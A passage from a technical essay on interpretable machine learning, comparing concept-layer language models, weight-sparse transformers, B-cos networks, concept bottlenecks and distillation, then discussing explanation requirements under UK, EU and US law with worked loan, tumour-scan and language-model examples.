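Named concepts should also let people change what a model does. In Guide Labs' own tests, this worked only moderately well. The company steered the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding their directions inside the transformer, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2. Near the end of the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the presence of the concept and 0.97 for the quality of the writing. Describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 and 1.59. Less frequent concepts responded worst, and roughly a third never activated at any strength.

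Guide Labs concluded that the model had never been trained with such edits, so it included them in the next stage of training. Steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The edit affects many layers before the concept layer, so the exact sum at the end doesn't predict its full effect.

An outside test was more discouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases and checked whether it recognised the dangerous ones. They then changed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of danger. On the cases that doctors had written for the study, the results were:

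| Edit | Missed dangers corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set the 20 relevant concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between relevant and random concepts was not statistically significant. Setting danger-related concepts to zero was the most successful of the targeted edits at the tested strengths, which is odd because it should have made the model miss more dangers if the concepts worked as their names suggest. The edits seem to have disturbed the model more than they corrected it.

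However, Steerling-8B could hardly do the task even before it was edited. It flagged 35% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so an edit had little sound judgement to restore. Basu and colleagues also describe its concepts as medical, although Guide Labs drew them from general web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. The study is good evidence that having named concepts doesn't make errors easy to fix, but weaker evidence about what the design could do in a more capable model.

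The same study steered Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, with a direction computed after training. At the highest steering strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed dangers and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. The models differ too much to compare directly, but the built-in concept layer didn't give Steerling-8B an advantage here.

The concept scores may be more useful for noticing patterns. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used them to study why Steerling-8B became more overconfident on health questions when its prompt included certain examples. The largest changes were in concepts for procedures and generic reasoning, not medicine. This suggests where to look next, but the experiment didn't test whether those concepts caused the overconfidence.

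### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach aims to make the transformer itself easier to trace. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so even when a neuron's meaning is clear, its effects are hard to follow through the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

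They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to end a string. A search procedure removed as many parts as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It removed a part by freezing it at its average activity rather than setting it to zero. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

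The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the signal from the "any mark" neuron to find the place where the string began.
3. The head copies the other neuron's value from there to the current position. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

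Freezing everything outside the circuits left performance on the tasks intact, while removing the circuits and keeping the rest badly damaged it.

A second circuit gives better evidence that such an account can be right, because the account of this circuit predicted a mistake. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an opening-bracket signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model treats the list as nested. One bracket in 10 gives 0.1, so it treats the list as flat. But two brackets in 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed this on the complete model, and found that ordinary models of similar ability could be led into the same mistake.

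### Capability, size and cost

Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gave both smaller circuits and better predictions, because training could place those weights among more possible connections. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

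A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run, which is far more than a concept layer adds. Computer chips process full blocks of numbers efficiently, but they lose much of that speed when the non-zero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

Understanding the circuits also takes work after training. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand, and they had chosen ones that looked simple. The parts in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which play no role in the explanation. A part with a clear function in one task may therefore do something else in another.

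In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied this problem for single weights across general text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to describe those places. They then restored the weight only in the places the program identified.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only in the described places lowers the loss to 2.002, the description recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places lowers the loss to 2.009, those places account for 10%. The description passes because the described places must recover at least 75% of the effect and the others no more than 25%. A description also can't cover more than half of all positions, since otherwise one that covered every position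 would get a perfect score.

Their comparison included a 2026 pair of models by Drori, one sparse and one ordinary, trained on simple stories. These are the shares of non-zero weights whose descriptions held up reliably on new text:

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary story model | 1.5% |
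| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity made a large difference. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the greatest effect on predictions passed the test, but most non-zero weights still had no reliable short description. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Other designs

Several other language models build a readable step into the computation. A Backpack model gives every word a set of fixed vectors for its different senses, so "bank" might have one for money and another for rivers. The model predicts the next word from a non-negative weighted sum of these vectors. A reader can inspect each sense and its contribution, but a transformer still computes the weights, much as it computes the concept values in Steerling-8B.

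Codebook features replace the network's internal vectors with combinations of entries from a learned dictionary. This avoids labeling concepts in advance, but someone has to work out afterwards what the entries mean. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* notes that researchers have tried this only on fairly small models and a limited set of tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes PRISM, which builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes and links each prototype to similar training examples. PRISM is better suited to tracing where an answer came from than to explaining how the model reasoned.

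### Named concepts or small circuits

Steerling-8B and the sparse models explain different parts of a prediction. If both wrote a closing quotation mark, Steerling-8B could show how much a concept such as "Python strings" contributed to it, while the sparse model's circuit would show how information about the opening mark reached the end of the string. Guide Labs chose the concept names before training, so every Steerling-8B output comes with an explanation in the same vocabulary. Gao and colleagues let the sparse model form its own parts, which avoids forcing human categories on it, but someone then has to find and describe each circuit.

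No published work has tested either approach at the scale of the leading commercial models. Gao and colleagues think it is infeasible to train a model that large with sparse weights. They hope instead to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and use them to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in ordinary models.

Guide Labs thinks a leading model with a concept layer is feasible, and estimates that the layer would take up less than 1% of the parameters. That estimate assumes the list stays at about 33,000 concepts, but the company also hopes to reach millions. With a million named concepts and proportionally more unnamed ones, the layer in an 8-billion-parameter model would be larger than the transformer it explains. Guide Labs stopped training after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so it is unknown whether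 the concepts would keep their meanings through extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results.

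## Altering a trained model so that it can be explained

Guide Labs and Gao's team built their models from scratch, which few organisations can afford to do with a large network. A hospital or bank usually starts with a model someone else has trained. It can alter that model instead of replacing it or explaining it as it stands. The result is a new model, so its explanations don't account for decisions the old one has already made.

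### Training on masked inputs

Checking an attribution by removing its top-ranked words raises the absence-baseline problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, address this problem during fine-tuning, when a general language model learns a particular task. They used RoBERTa, which learned language by filling in masked tokens. Such models are usually trained with only 12 or 15% of their tokens masked, but the check may mask all of them.

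The method does not change the model's architecture. It leaves half the texts in each training batch complete. For each of the others, it picks a masking rate at random between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the tokens. Across 16 datasets, accuracy on complete texts did not fall, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Masking every text did lower accuracy.

When every token is masked, only the length of the text remains, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common answer. Models given ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, while those given the new training did not. In a statistical test of the models' internal activity, masked texts consistently looked familiar only after the new training.

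Madsen and colleagues could then compare attribution methods by how much faster accuracy fell when they masked the top-ranked words instead of random ones. On film-review sentences, occlusion scored 51.6, integrated gradients 31.8 and gradient-times-input −3.7, which is worse than random. A search for the most damaging masking order scored 56.4, but it directly optimised the measure used to score it.

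These scores can't measure how much more faithful the explanations became, because the check isn't valid on the ordinary model. The training does clearly add a usable test. RoBERTa also had an advantage because its pretraining had already used the mask token. Models that generate text one token at a time usually have no mask token, and the paper leaves them to future work.

A more ambitious approach trains a second network to choose which words the classifier sees, and those words serve as the explanation. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues warn that the second network can learn to encode the answer in its choice. For example, it could pass on only a comma for positive reviews and only a full stop for negative ones. The classifier would then label the reviews correctly, but the explanation would be useless to a reader.

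### B-cos networks

For any one picture, many ordinary image networks already reduce to a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. This makes a poor explanation because the constant belongs to no pixel and the weights look like noise. *B-cos Networks* (2022) proposed a different kind of neuron to fix both problems in convolutional networks, and Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended it to transformers. The neuron computes

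$$(\hat w\cdot x)\;|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

where ŵ is the neuron's weight vector scaled to length 1, the cosine measures how closely x and ŵ point in the same direction, and B is a setting, often 2. There is no added constant.

The input x = (3, 4) has length 5. A neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction, so it returns 5, the largest output it can give for an input of that length. For a neuron with weights (1, 0), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input is 0.6, so it returns their product, 1.8. To get strong outputs, training has to turn the weights towards patterns in the input, so the weights come to resemble the patterns the network detects.

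Once the input is known, each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrices of all the layers multiply together into one:

$$f(x)=W(x)\,x$$

Suppose the two neurons above feed a third with weights (1, 0). It receives (5, 1.8) and returns 4.70. Multiplying the layers together gives weights of 0.565 and 0.753 on the original inputs, so the inputs contribute 1.69 and 3.01, which add up to the output of 4.70.

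This accounts exactly for one output, but W changes with x, so the same W may not predict the output for a different input. In the neuron with weights (1, 0), the second input has a contribution of zero, but setting it to zero would raise the output from 1.8 to 3 because the input would then point in the same direction as the weights.

### Converting an existing network

Until 2024, anyone who wanted a B-cos network had to train it from scratch. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) showed in *B-cosification* how to convert a trained conventional network into one. Most of their steps rewrite the network without changing its outputs, but raising B from 1 to 2 and deleting the constants do change them. They then retrained each network on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data.

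To test the explanations, they arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on its own picture. The share for ResNet-18 rose from 21% to 88%, about the same as for a B-cos network trained from scratch. Without deleting the constants, it reached only 47%. The accuracy results varied more:

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Passes needed to match training from scratch |
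|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 29 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 18 |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 10 |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 57 |
| ViT-L with convolutional first layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | never did |

Over all twelve networks in the study, conversion beat training from scratch by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Arya and colleagues report that it was also 5.2 times as fast on average, but that figure covers only the ten converted networks that caught up with their counterparts trained from scratch. It also excludes the time spent training the original network, so it applies only to someone who already has a trained network. The converted networks had more training in total, which probably accounts for some of their lead. The newer ResNet-50, originally the most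 accurate network, lost the most, at 3.6 points.

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two similar language models to B-cos models while fine-tuning them, with B set to 1.5. BERT's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech, but from 94.1% to 89.9% on film reviews. The converted BERT's explanations took less than 1/400 as long to compute as sampled Shapley values.

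To test faithfulness without masking words, they joined texts from different classes and checked how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on its own text. On news, the converted BERT scored 87.9%, compared with 84.5% for the best post-hoc method on the ordinary BERT. On hate speech, the scores were 77.6% and 67.2%. But on film reviews, where the conversion reduced accuracy the most, the converted model scored 70.3%, slightly below the 71.3% for sampled Shapley values on the ordinary BERT. The converted model did better on all three datasets in tests that masked words, though the unfamiliar gaps this left in the text may have affected those results.

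Conversion can also change what a model relies on. In the hate-speech data, 49% of the test posts containing the word "black" had a positive label. The ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of these posts and the converted one to 57%, while a version with B raised to 2.5 gave it to 74%. Wang and colleagues point out that clearer explanations make such shortcuts easier to find, but here the conversion also strengthened the shortcut.

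### Fitting concepts to a frozen network

A concept bottleneck normally needs concept labels throughout its training data. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by freezing a trained network and replacing only its ending:

1. For each concept, such as stripes, collect 50 pairs of pictures with and without it. These can come from another dataset.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups using the network's internal vectors. The direction that separates them stands for the concept.
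3. Score each training picture by how far its vector extends in each concept's direction.
4. Fit a linear model with few non-zero weights that predicts the class from these scores.

If the concepts aren't enough, a second linear model can read the original vector directly and supply what they miss. This is the residual.

| Task | Measure | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
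|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| 200 bird species | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, original dataset | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, new dataset | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Eight medical concepts nearly preserved accuracy on the original skin dataset, but 170 general ones reduced accuracy by 18 points on the 100 kinds of object. The residual recovered most of the loss, but it lets information bypass the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that this made edits less effective in models that had learned misleading associations, such as a model whose training pictures of tables all included a dog. Deleting the misleading concept and rescaling the other weights raised accuracy on new pictures by 9.3 points without the residual and 5.8 with it. In a separate study, 30 volunteers chose which concepts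 to delete, and the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 with it.

A frozen network may not represent the concepts well. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that probes on an ordinary network predicted known concepts with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.84 for networks trained on the concepts. Concept scores fitted after training can also leak information about the class. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a bottleneck whose concept scores came from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Replacing the model's concept scores with the correct values sharply lowered accuracy, when it should have raised it, because the final layer relied on class information in the exact scores.

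Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, aim for a network that responds when a doctor corrects a concept. They train a probe to read concepts from an intermediate vector z. When the doctor supplies corrected values c′, a search finds a nearby vector z′ that the probe reads as c′:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}\bigl(q(z'),\,c'\bigr)+d(z,z')$$

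Here q is the probe, d is the distance between the two vectors, and λ is the weight given to the correction. The later layers then compute a new answer from z′. Fine-tuning retrains only those layers, so that correct concepts lead to correct answers.

On chest X-rays, corrections didn't help the original network, and they either had little effect on a post-hoc bottleneck or made it worse. After the network was fine-tuned, corrections helped it more than they helped a bottleneck trained from the start. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can make an already trained network respond to corrections. It is weaker evidence about the network's uncorrected predictions, because the later layers learned during fine-tuning to use concept information that the search had put into the vector.

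### Distilling the model into a transparent one

Distillation produces a separate model, called the student, by fitting a decision tree or additive model to the trained model's outputs on many inputs. The trained model, called the teacher, can label as many invented inputs as needed for training.

If the student replaces the teacher, its explanations are exact, because they describe the model that now makes the decisions. The student may be less accurate than the teacher, however, and the difference can't be calculated from how often the two agree. If the teacher is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and the student agrees with it on 95%, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

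If the teacher stays in use, the student is a surrogate, and a student that imitates the teacher closely can still explain it poorly. Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone who leaves the telephone number blank, which 0.5% of applicants do. If the student is a rule list in which each rule must correct at least 1% of cases, it will leave this rule out. It can still agree with the bank's model on 99.5% of applicants, but it will give the wrong reasons to those who left the number blank, whose rejections are the strangest.

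The error can also affect everyone. An additive student of the loan tree has only one curve per input, so it treats a clean record as equally helpful to every applicant, when in the tree it helps only high earners. Adding a term that combines income and record would fix this small example, but a large network may contain interactions among dozens of inputs.

A simple model may predict the real outcomes well even if it can't copy a complicated teacher, as Rudin and colleagues argued about surrogates. Anyone planning to deploy the student should therefore also train the same kind of model directly on the outcomes and compare the two.

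### Early or late

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that interpretability constraints work best while a model's representations are forming. Fine-tuning offers weaker guarantees because it has to restructure existing representations. The report presents no experiment alongside this argument, but the work on altered models allows a partial test.

For images, the B-cos results mostly count against the claim. Converted networks gave explanations about as good as those of networks trained under the constraint from the start, and ten of the twelve were more accurate. For language models, Wang and colleagues varied the timing on film reviews:

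| When they converted BERT | Accuracy | Attribution on the right text |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 passes of task training, with 5 more afterwards | 90.3% | 69.7% |
| Before 5 passes on general text and 5 on the task | 90.4% | 71.2% |
| Before 20 passes on general text and 5 on the task | 91.8% | 76.7% |

With similar amounts of training, converting earlier improved the explanations by only 1.5 points. The last row is clearly better, but the late version had less extra training, so the gain may come from the amount of training instead of the timing. All three versions also started from a pretrained BERT. A B-cos model that started from random weights did worse, at 88.4% and 60.9%, but it had no pretraining, so it doesn't test the claim either.

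Experiments with concepts give the claim more support. In an artificial task from Laguna and colleagues where the concepts determined the answer, a bottleneck trained from the start predicted the concepts with an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.716 for a probe on the ordinary network. But the bottleneck had concept labels for its whole training set, while the probe learned from a smaller validation set. On the X-rays, where the concepts were probably incomplete, the bottleneck trained from the start was worse at diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.765 compared with 0.808 for the fine-tuned network. It had apparently lost information that the ordinary network kept, because it was trained through the concepts.

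The kind of property being added seems to matter more than when it is added. Developers can add familiarity with missing inputs or an exact sum of contributions late, because both concern how the network handles its inputs, not what its internal parts mean. Named concepts are harder to add late, since the network may already have discarded a concept or mixed it with others. Even Steerling-8B, which had its concepts from the start, responded better to steering after Guide Labs included steering edits in a later stage of training. None of these studies has tested the claim directly by adding the same concept layer to a finished language model of the same size, with the same data and total computation.

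## Choosing a model when explanations will be needed

Named concepts, exact sums and readable curves are worth having only if somebody will use them, so it makes sense to start choosing a model by asking who will read its explanations and what they will do with them. A rejected borrower may want to contest the decision, while a doctor may want to correct a value that the model got wrong. An auditor may need to know whether the model treats women differently, and an engineer may be looking for a bug. An explanation that helps the engineer may not help the borrower.

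### A procedure

1. Name the reader and what they will do with the explanation.
2. Write down what must be true of the explanation for that to work.
3. Rule out the model families that can't supply it.
4. Train the remaining candidates on your own data, along with the most accurate model of any kind. Decide beforehand how small a difference in accuracy is too small to matter.
5. If a candidate comes within that margin, use it. If none does, decide whether to give up some accuracy, some of the guarantee or some of the automation.

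The guarantee in step 2 does most of the work:

| Reader and purpose | What the explanation must guarantee | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant contesting a decision | The stated reasons are the ones the model used, and a stated change would have altered the result | Rule lists, small trees and additive models. For other models, a rerun with the changed facts answers the second half |
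| Doctor correcting a value | The output responds sensibly to the correction | Additive models, concept bottlenecks, some networks after fine-tuning |
| Auditor looking for a forbidden influence | A statement about all cases, or about a known share of them | Models small enough to read in full. For others, statistical tests on many queries |
| Engineer looking for a bug | A lead that is worth testing | Almost any method on almost any model |

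Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, say that explanations should be real-time, accurate, actionable, understandable to people and consistent. They conclude that the future lies in neural networks designed to be interpretable, rather than in explaining black boxes or going back to traditional models. The table suggests that the choice depends on who needs the explanation. A post-hoc method may be enough for an engineer, who can wait an hour for an explanation and tolerate a wrong one, but the applicant can't easily detect a wrong explanation.

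### What the law requires

None of the main rules on explanation in the UK, the EU and the US requires a transparent model, though UK guidance comes closest. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises organisations to consider their field, the possible harm and the kind of data. It says that if the data describe people's circumstances or behaviour, organisations should prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes, because of the risk of discrimination. It also says that more complex models may suit biological or physical data, though safety and performance should count heavily when the stakes are high.

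The ICO still allows black-box models, but it says an organisation should first consider the risks, make sure it has the resources to run the model responsibly, and find explanation tools that suit the field. The organisation should also record why it chose the model.

The guidance classes 11 common techniques as broadly interpretable and four as broadly black boxes. This split is a crude guide to which models people can explain. Random forests are classed as black boxes alongside neural networks, although TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values for a forest's average score in a fraction of a second. Decision trees are classed as interpretable, with a warning that this depends on the number of inputs.

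EU law focuses on what the affected person learns. *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which seems to leave little room for a surrogate that gives plausible but wrong reasons.

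The CJEU also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A bank that uses a transparent model could still break the law if it only sent the applicant a printout of the model. If the bank claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

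This ruling interprets the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

The EU's AI Act also has two relevant provisions, though their dates have become complicated. One of them, Article 13, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not specify a type of model. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy and known risks, but need to describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

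Article 13 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The law firm Cooley gives credit as an example of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

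Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

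It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended start dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* don't postpone it, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date is still August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027, so the right may not yet cover any systems.

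The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on the article. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should give people enough information to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. A list of influential inputs would not be enough for this, since the breach could be biased training data or a lack of human oversight.

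The US rule for credit is older and narrower. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, and models that are hard to explain are not exempt. But according to the official commentary, lenders needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

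### A refused loan

Suppose a bank turns down an applicant who wants to contest the refusal, or to find out what would get her approved next time. For the first, she needs the model's real reasons. For the second, she needs to know which changes would be enough. An additive scorecard can supply both. This one has a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Average for applicants who just passed |
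|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 47 | 38 |
| Payment record | 20 | 28 | 31 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 27 | 22 |
| Time at address | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| **Total** | **90** | **114** | **102** |

The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to find the principal reasons for a low score in either of two ways. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. She is 12 points below average on income, so income is the main reason. Or the lender can compare her with applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark. She is only 3 points below them on income but 11 below on payment record, so payment record becomes the main reason. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore lawfully give her different main reasons.

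The comparison with all applicants gives exactly the interventional Shapley values of the scorecard. The scorecard also shows her what would have been enough for approval, which the comparison does not. She is 10 points short, so if an income of £38,000 is worth 45 points, the bank would have approved her at that income with everything else unchanged. The EU court had this kind of information in mind.

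A bank with a black-box model could answer the same question by changing the income on her form and running the model again, but it would have to do this separately for every change she might ask about. With the scorecard, she or an adviser can see every way to gain 10 points, and there can't be a hidden exception.

Next, the bank has to measure how much accuracy it loses by using the transparent model. Its comparison should include a current tabular foundation model. If that model would avoid 40 more defaults a year, at £5,000 each, using the transparent model costs the bank £200,000 a year. The bank can compare that with the cost of explaining and defending refusals some other way.

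If the gap is large, the bank can use the black box to improve the scorecard instead of replacing it. The ICO calls a black box used this way a "challenger" model, and reports that some banks and insurers already use challengers while keeping interpretable models for decisions about customers. If the challenger showed, for example, that high debt matters only for people with irregular income, the bank could add a term to the scorecard for that pair of inputs. The bank should document how it uses the challenger. If the challenger's results influence real decisions, the ICO expects the bank to explain it to the same standard as the scorecard.

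Testing can't easily replace explanation here, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a model wrongly refused everyone from one small town, the bank would see no defaults there and have no evidence of the mistake. The refused applicants are the most likely to notice it, but only if the bank tells them why they were refused.

The strongest argument against requiring additive models is that lenders need the freedom to change models. Under such a rule, they could lose more accuracy each time a stronger kind of model appeared, as tabular foundation models have. A law that specifies what lenders must tell applicants, but lets them choose the model, will stay suitable for longer. However, a lender that changes its model has to check its explanations again each time. For an ordinary loan, an additive scorecard is the sensible default, and the lender should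 have to show a substantial gain before it uses anything else.

### Do transparent models help people catch mistakes?

A bank might also expect its own staff to spot the scorecard's errors, but the evidence for this is poor. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw how the model calculated its predictions, and others saw a black box that made the same predictions. The models used either two or eight inputs.

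People who saw the inner workings of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw a transparent model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. This was probably due to information overload, as participants busy with the weights may have paid less attention to the odd apartment.

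This is good evidence against relying on a transparent model to keep reviewers alert. It is less relevant to the applicant, who has one case to check and knows its facts better than anyone. It also has little bearing on experts who examine a whole model before anyone uses it, which is how doctors would catch a misleading term like the one for asthma.

Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which an AI helped a total of 731 people solve mazes. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that explanations often fail because they don't make checking much easier. In a difficult maze, a highlighted route reduced overreliance, since following a route takes less work than finding one. A list of model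 weights doesn't make the price of an apartment similarly easy to check.

### A tumour in a scan

Suppose a hospital wants software to find tumours in scans for a radiologist, who will decide whether to order a biopsy. She mainly needs to know whether there is a tumour, and an explanation of the model's output matters only if it helps her decide. An additive model of pixel brightness wouldn't find many tumours, so the realistic candidates are convolutional networks and vision transformers, perhaps with a concept bottleneck.

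Many people think hospitals should focus on testing such systems instead of explaining them. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories have often been wrong, so careful evidence that a treatment works is a better guide than a convincing account of why it should.

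Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a similar argument about heat maps in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. A map may highlight the right part of a lung without showing what the network detected there. The doctor has to guess, and people tend to assume that the network used the same features they would have looked for. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by ESMO, a European cancer society, reached a compatible conclusion about AI-based biomarkers. The panel considered performance, generalisability and reliable reference answers essential, but only recommended explainability.

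A randomised study of 457 US clinicians supports these doubts. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked them to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with help from an AI model and sometimes with heat maps as well:

| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
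| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and the difference was not statistically significant. The heat maps should have mattered most with this model, because they could have shown that it was relying on irrelevant features.

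Testing has limits too. A pill contains the same drug in every hospital, but a network's inputs can change with the scanner and the patients. Tests on the hospital's own records can also miss an error that the model learned from those records, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. Tests also need a lot of data. If a network finds all 59 tumours in a test, the hospital can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of tumours, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one scan in 200 contains a tumour, collecting 59 takes nearly 12,000 scans, and the hospital may need that many again for each type of scanner.

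Even so, testing deserves priority here, because a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the model was right, whereas a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The hospital can also ask for output that is easy to check, such as an outline of a suspected tumour, which the radiologist can compare directly with the scan. Innani and colleagues count such outlines as a form of interpretability, because a specialist can judge them even if the network that drew them is opaque. But outlines don't help with tumours the network misses, so the hospital has to rely on testing for those.

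Heat maps are still useful during development, when they may show that a network is responding to pen marks or a scanner's signature. Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least one gradient-based method together with one that alters the image, and describing where they disagree. They suggest altering the image by blurring a region or filling it with neighbouring tissue instead of blacking it out. They also note that US and European regulators haven't specified how much evidence of explainability is enough, so developers don't know what to submit.

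Article 86, the law on individual explanations, covers only Annex III systems, so it generally won't apply to a tumour detector that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. The hospital should therefore choose the network that performs best in independent tests, including tests on its own scanners, and prefer one that draws outlines if accuracy is similar.

### A general-purpose language model

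A company that gives its staff a general-purpose language model can't complete step 1 of the procedure, because it doesn't know who will need an explanation, or for what. One employee may use the model to draft a letter and another to rank job applicants. The company therefore has to apply the procedure to each use instead of to the model.

Many uses need no explanation because people can check the result. An employee can read a letter before sending it, and a programmer can run tests on code. But a rejected job applicant needs the real reasons for the ranking, and a language model's written reasoning may leave them out. People can't trace how a model with a concept layer, such as Steerling-8B, reached its concepts, and the model is much less capable than the leading ones. No available language model passes step 3.

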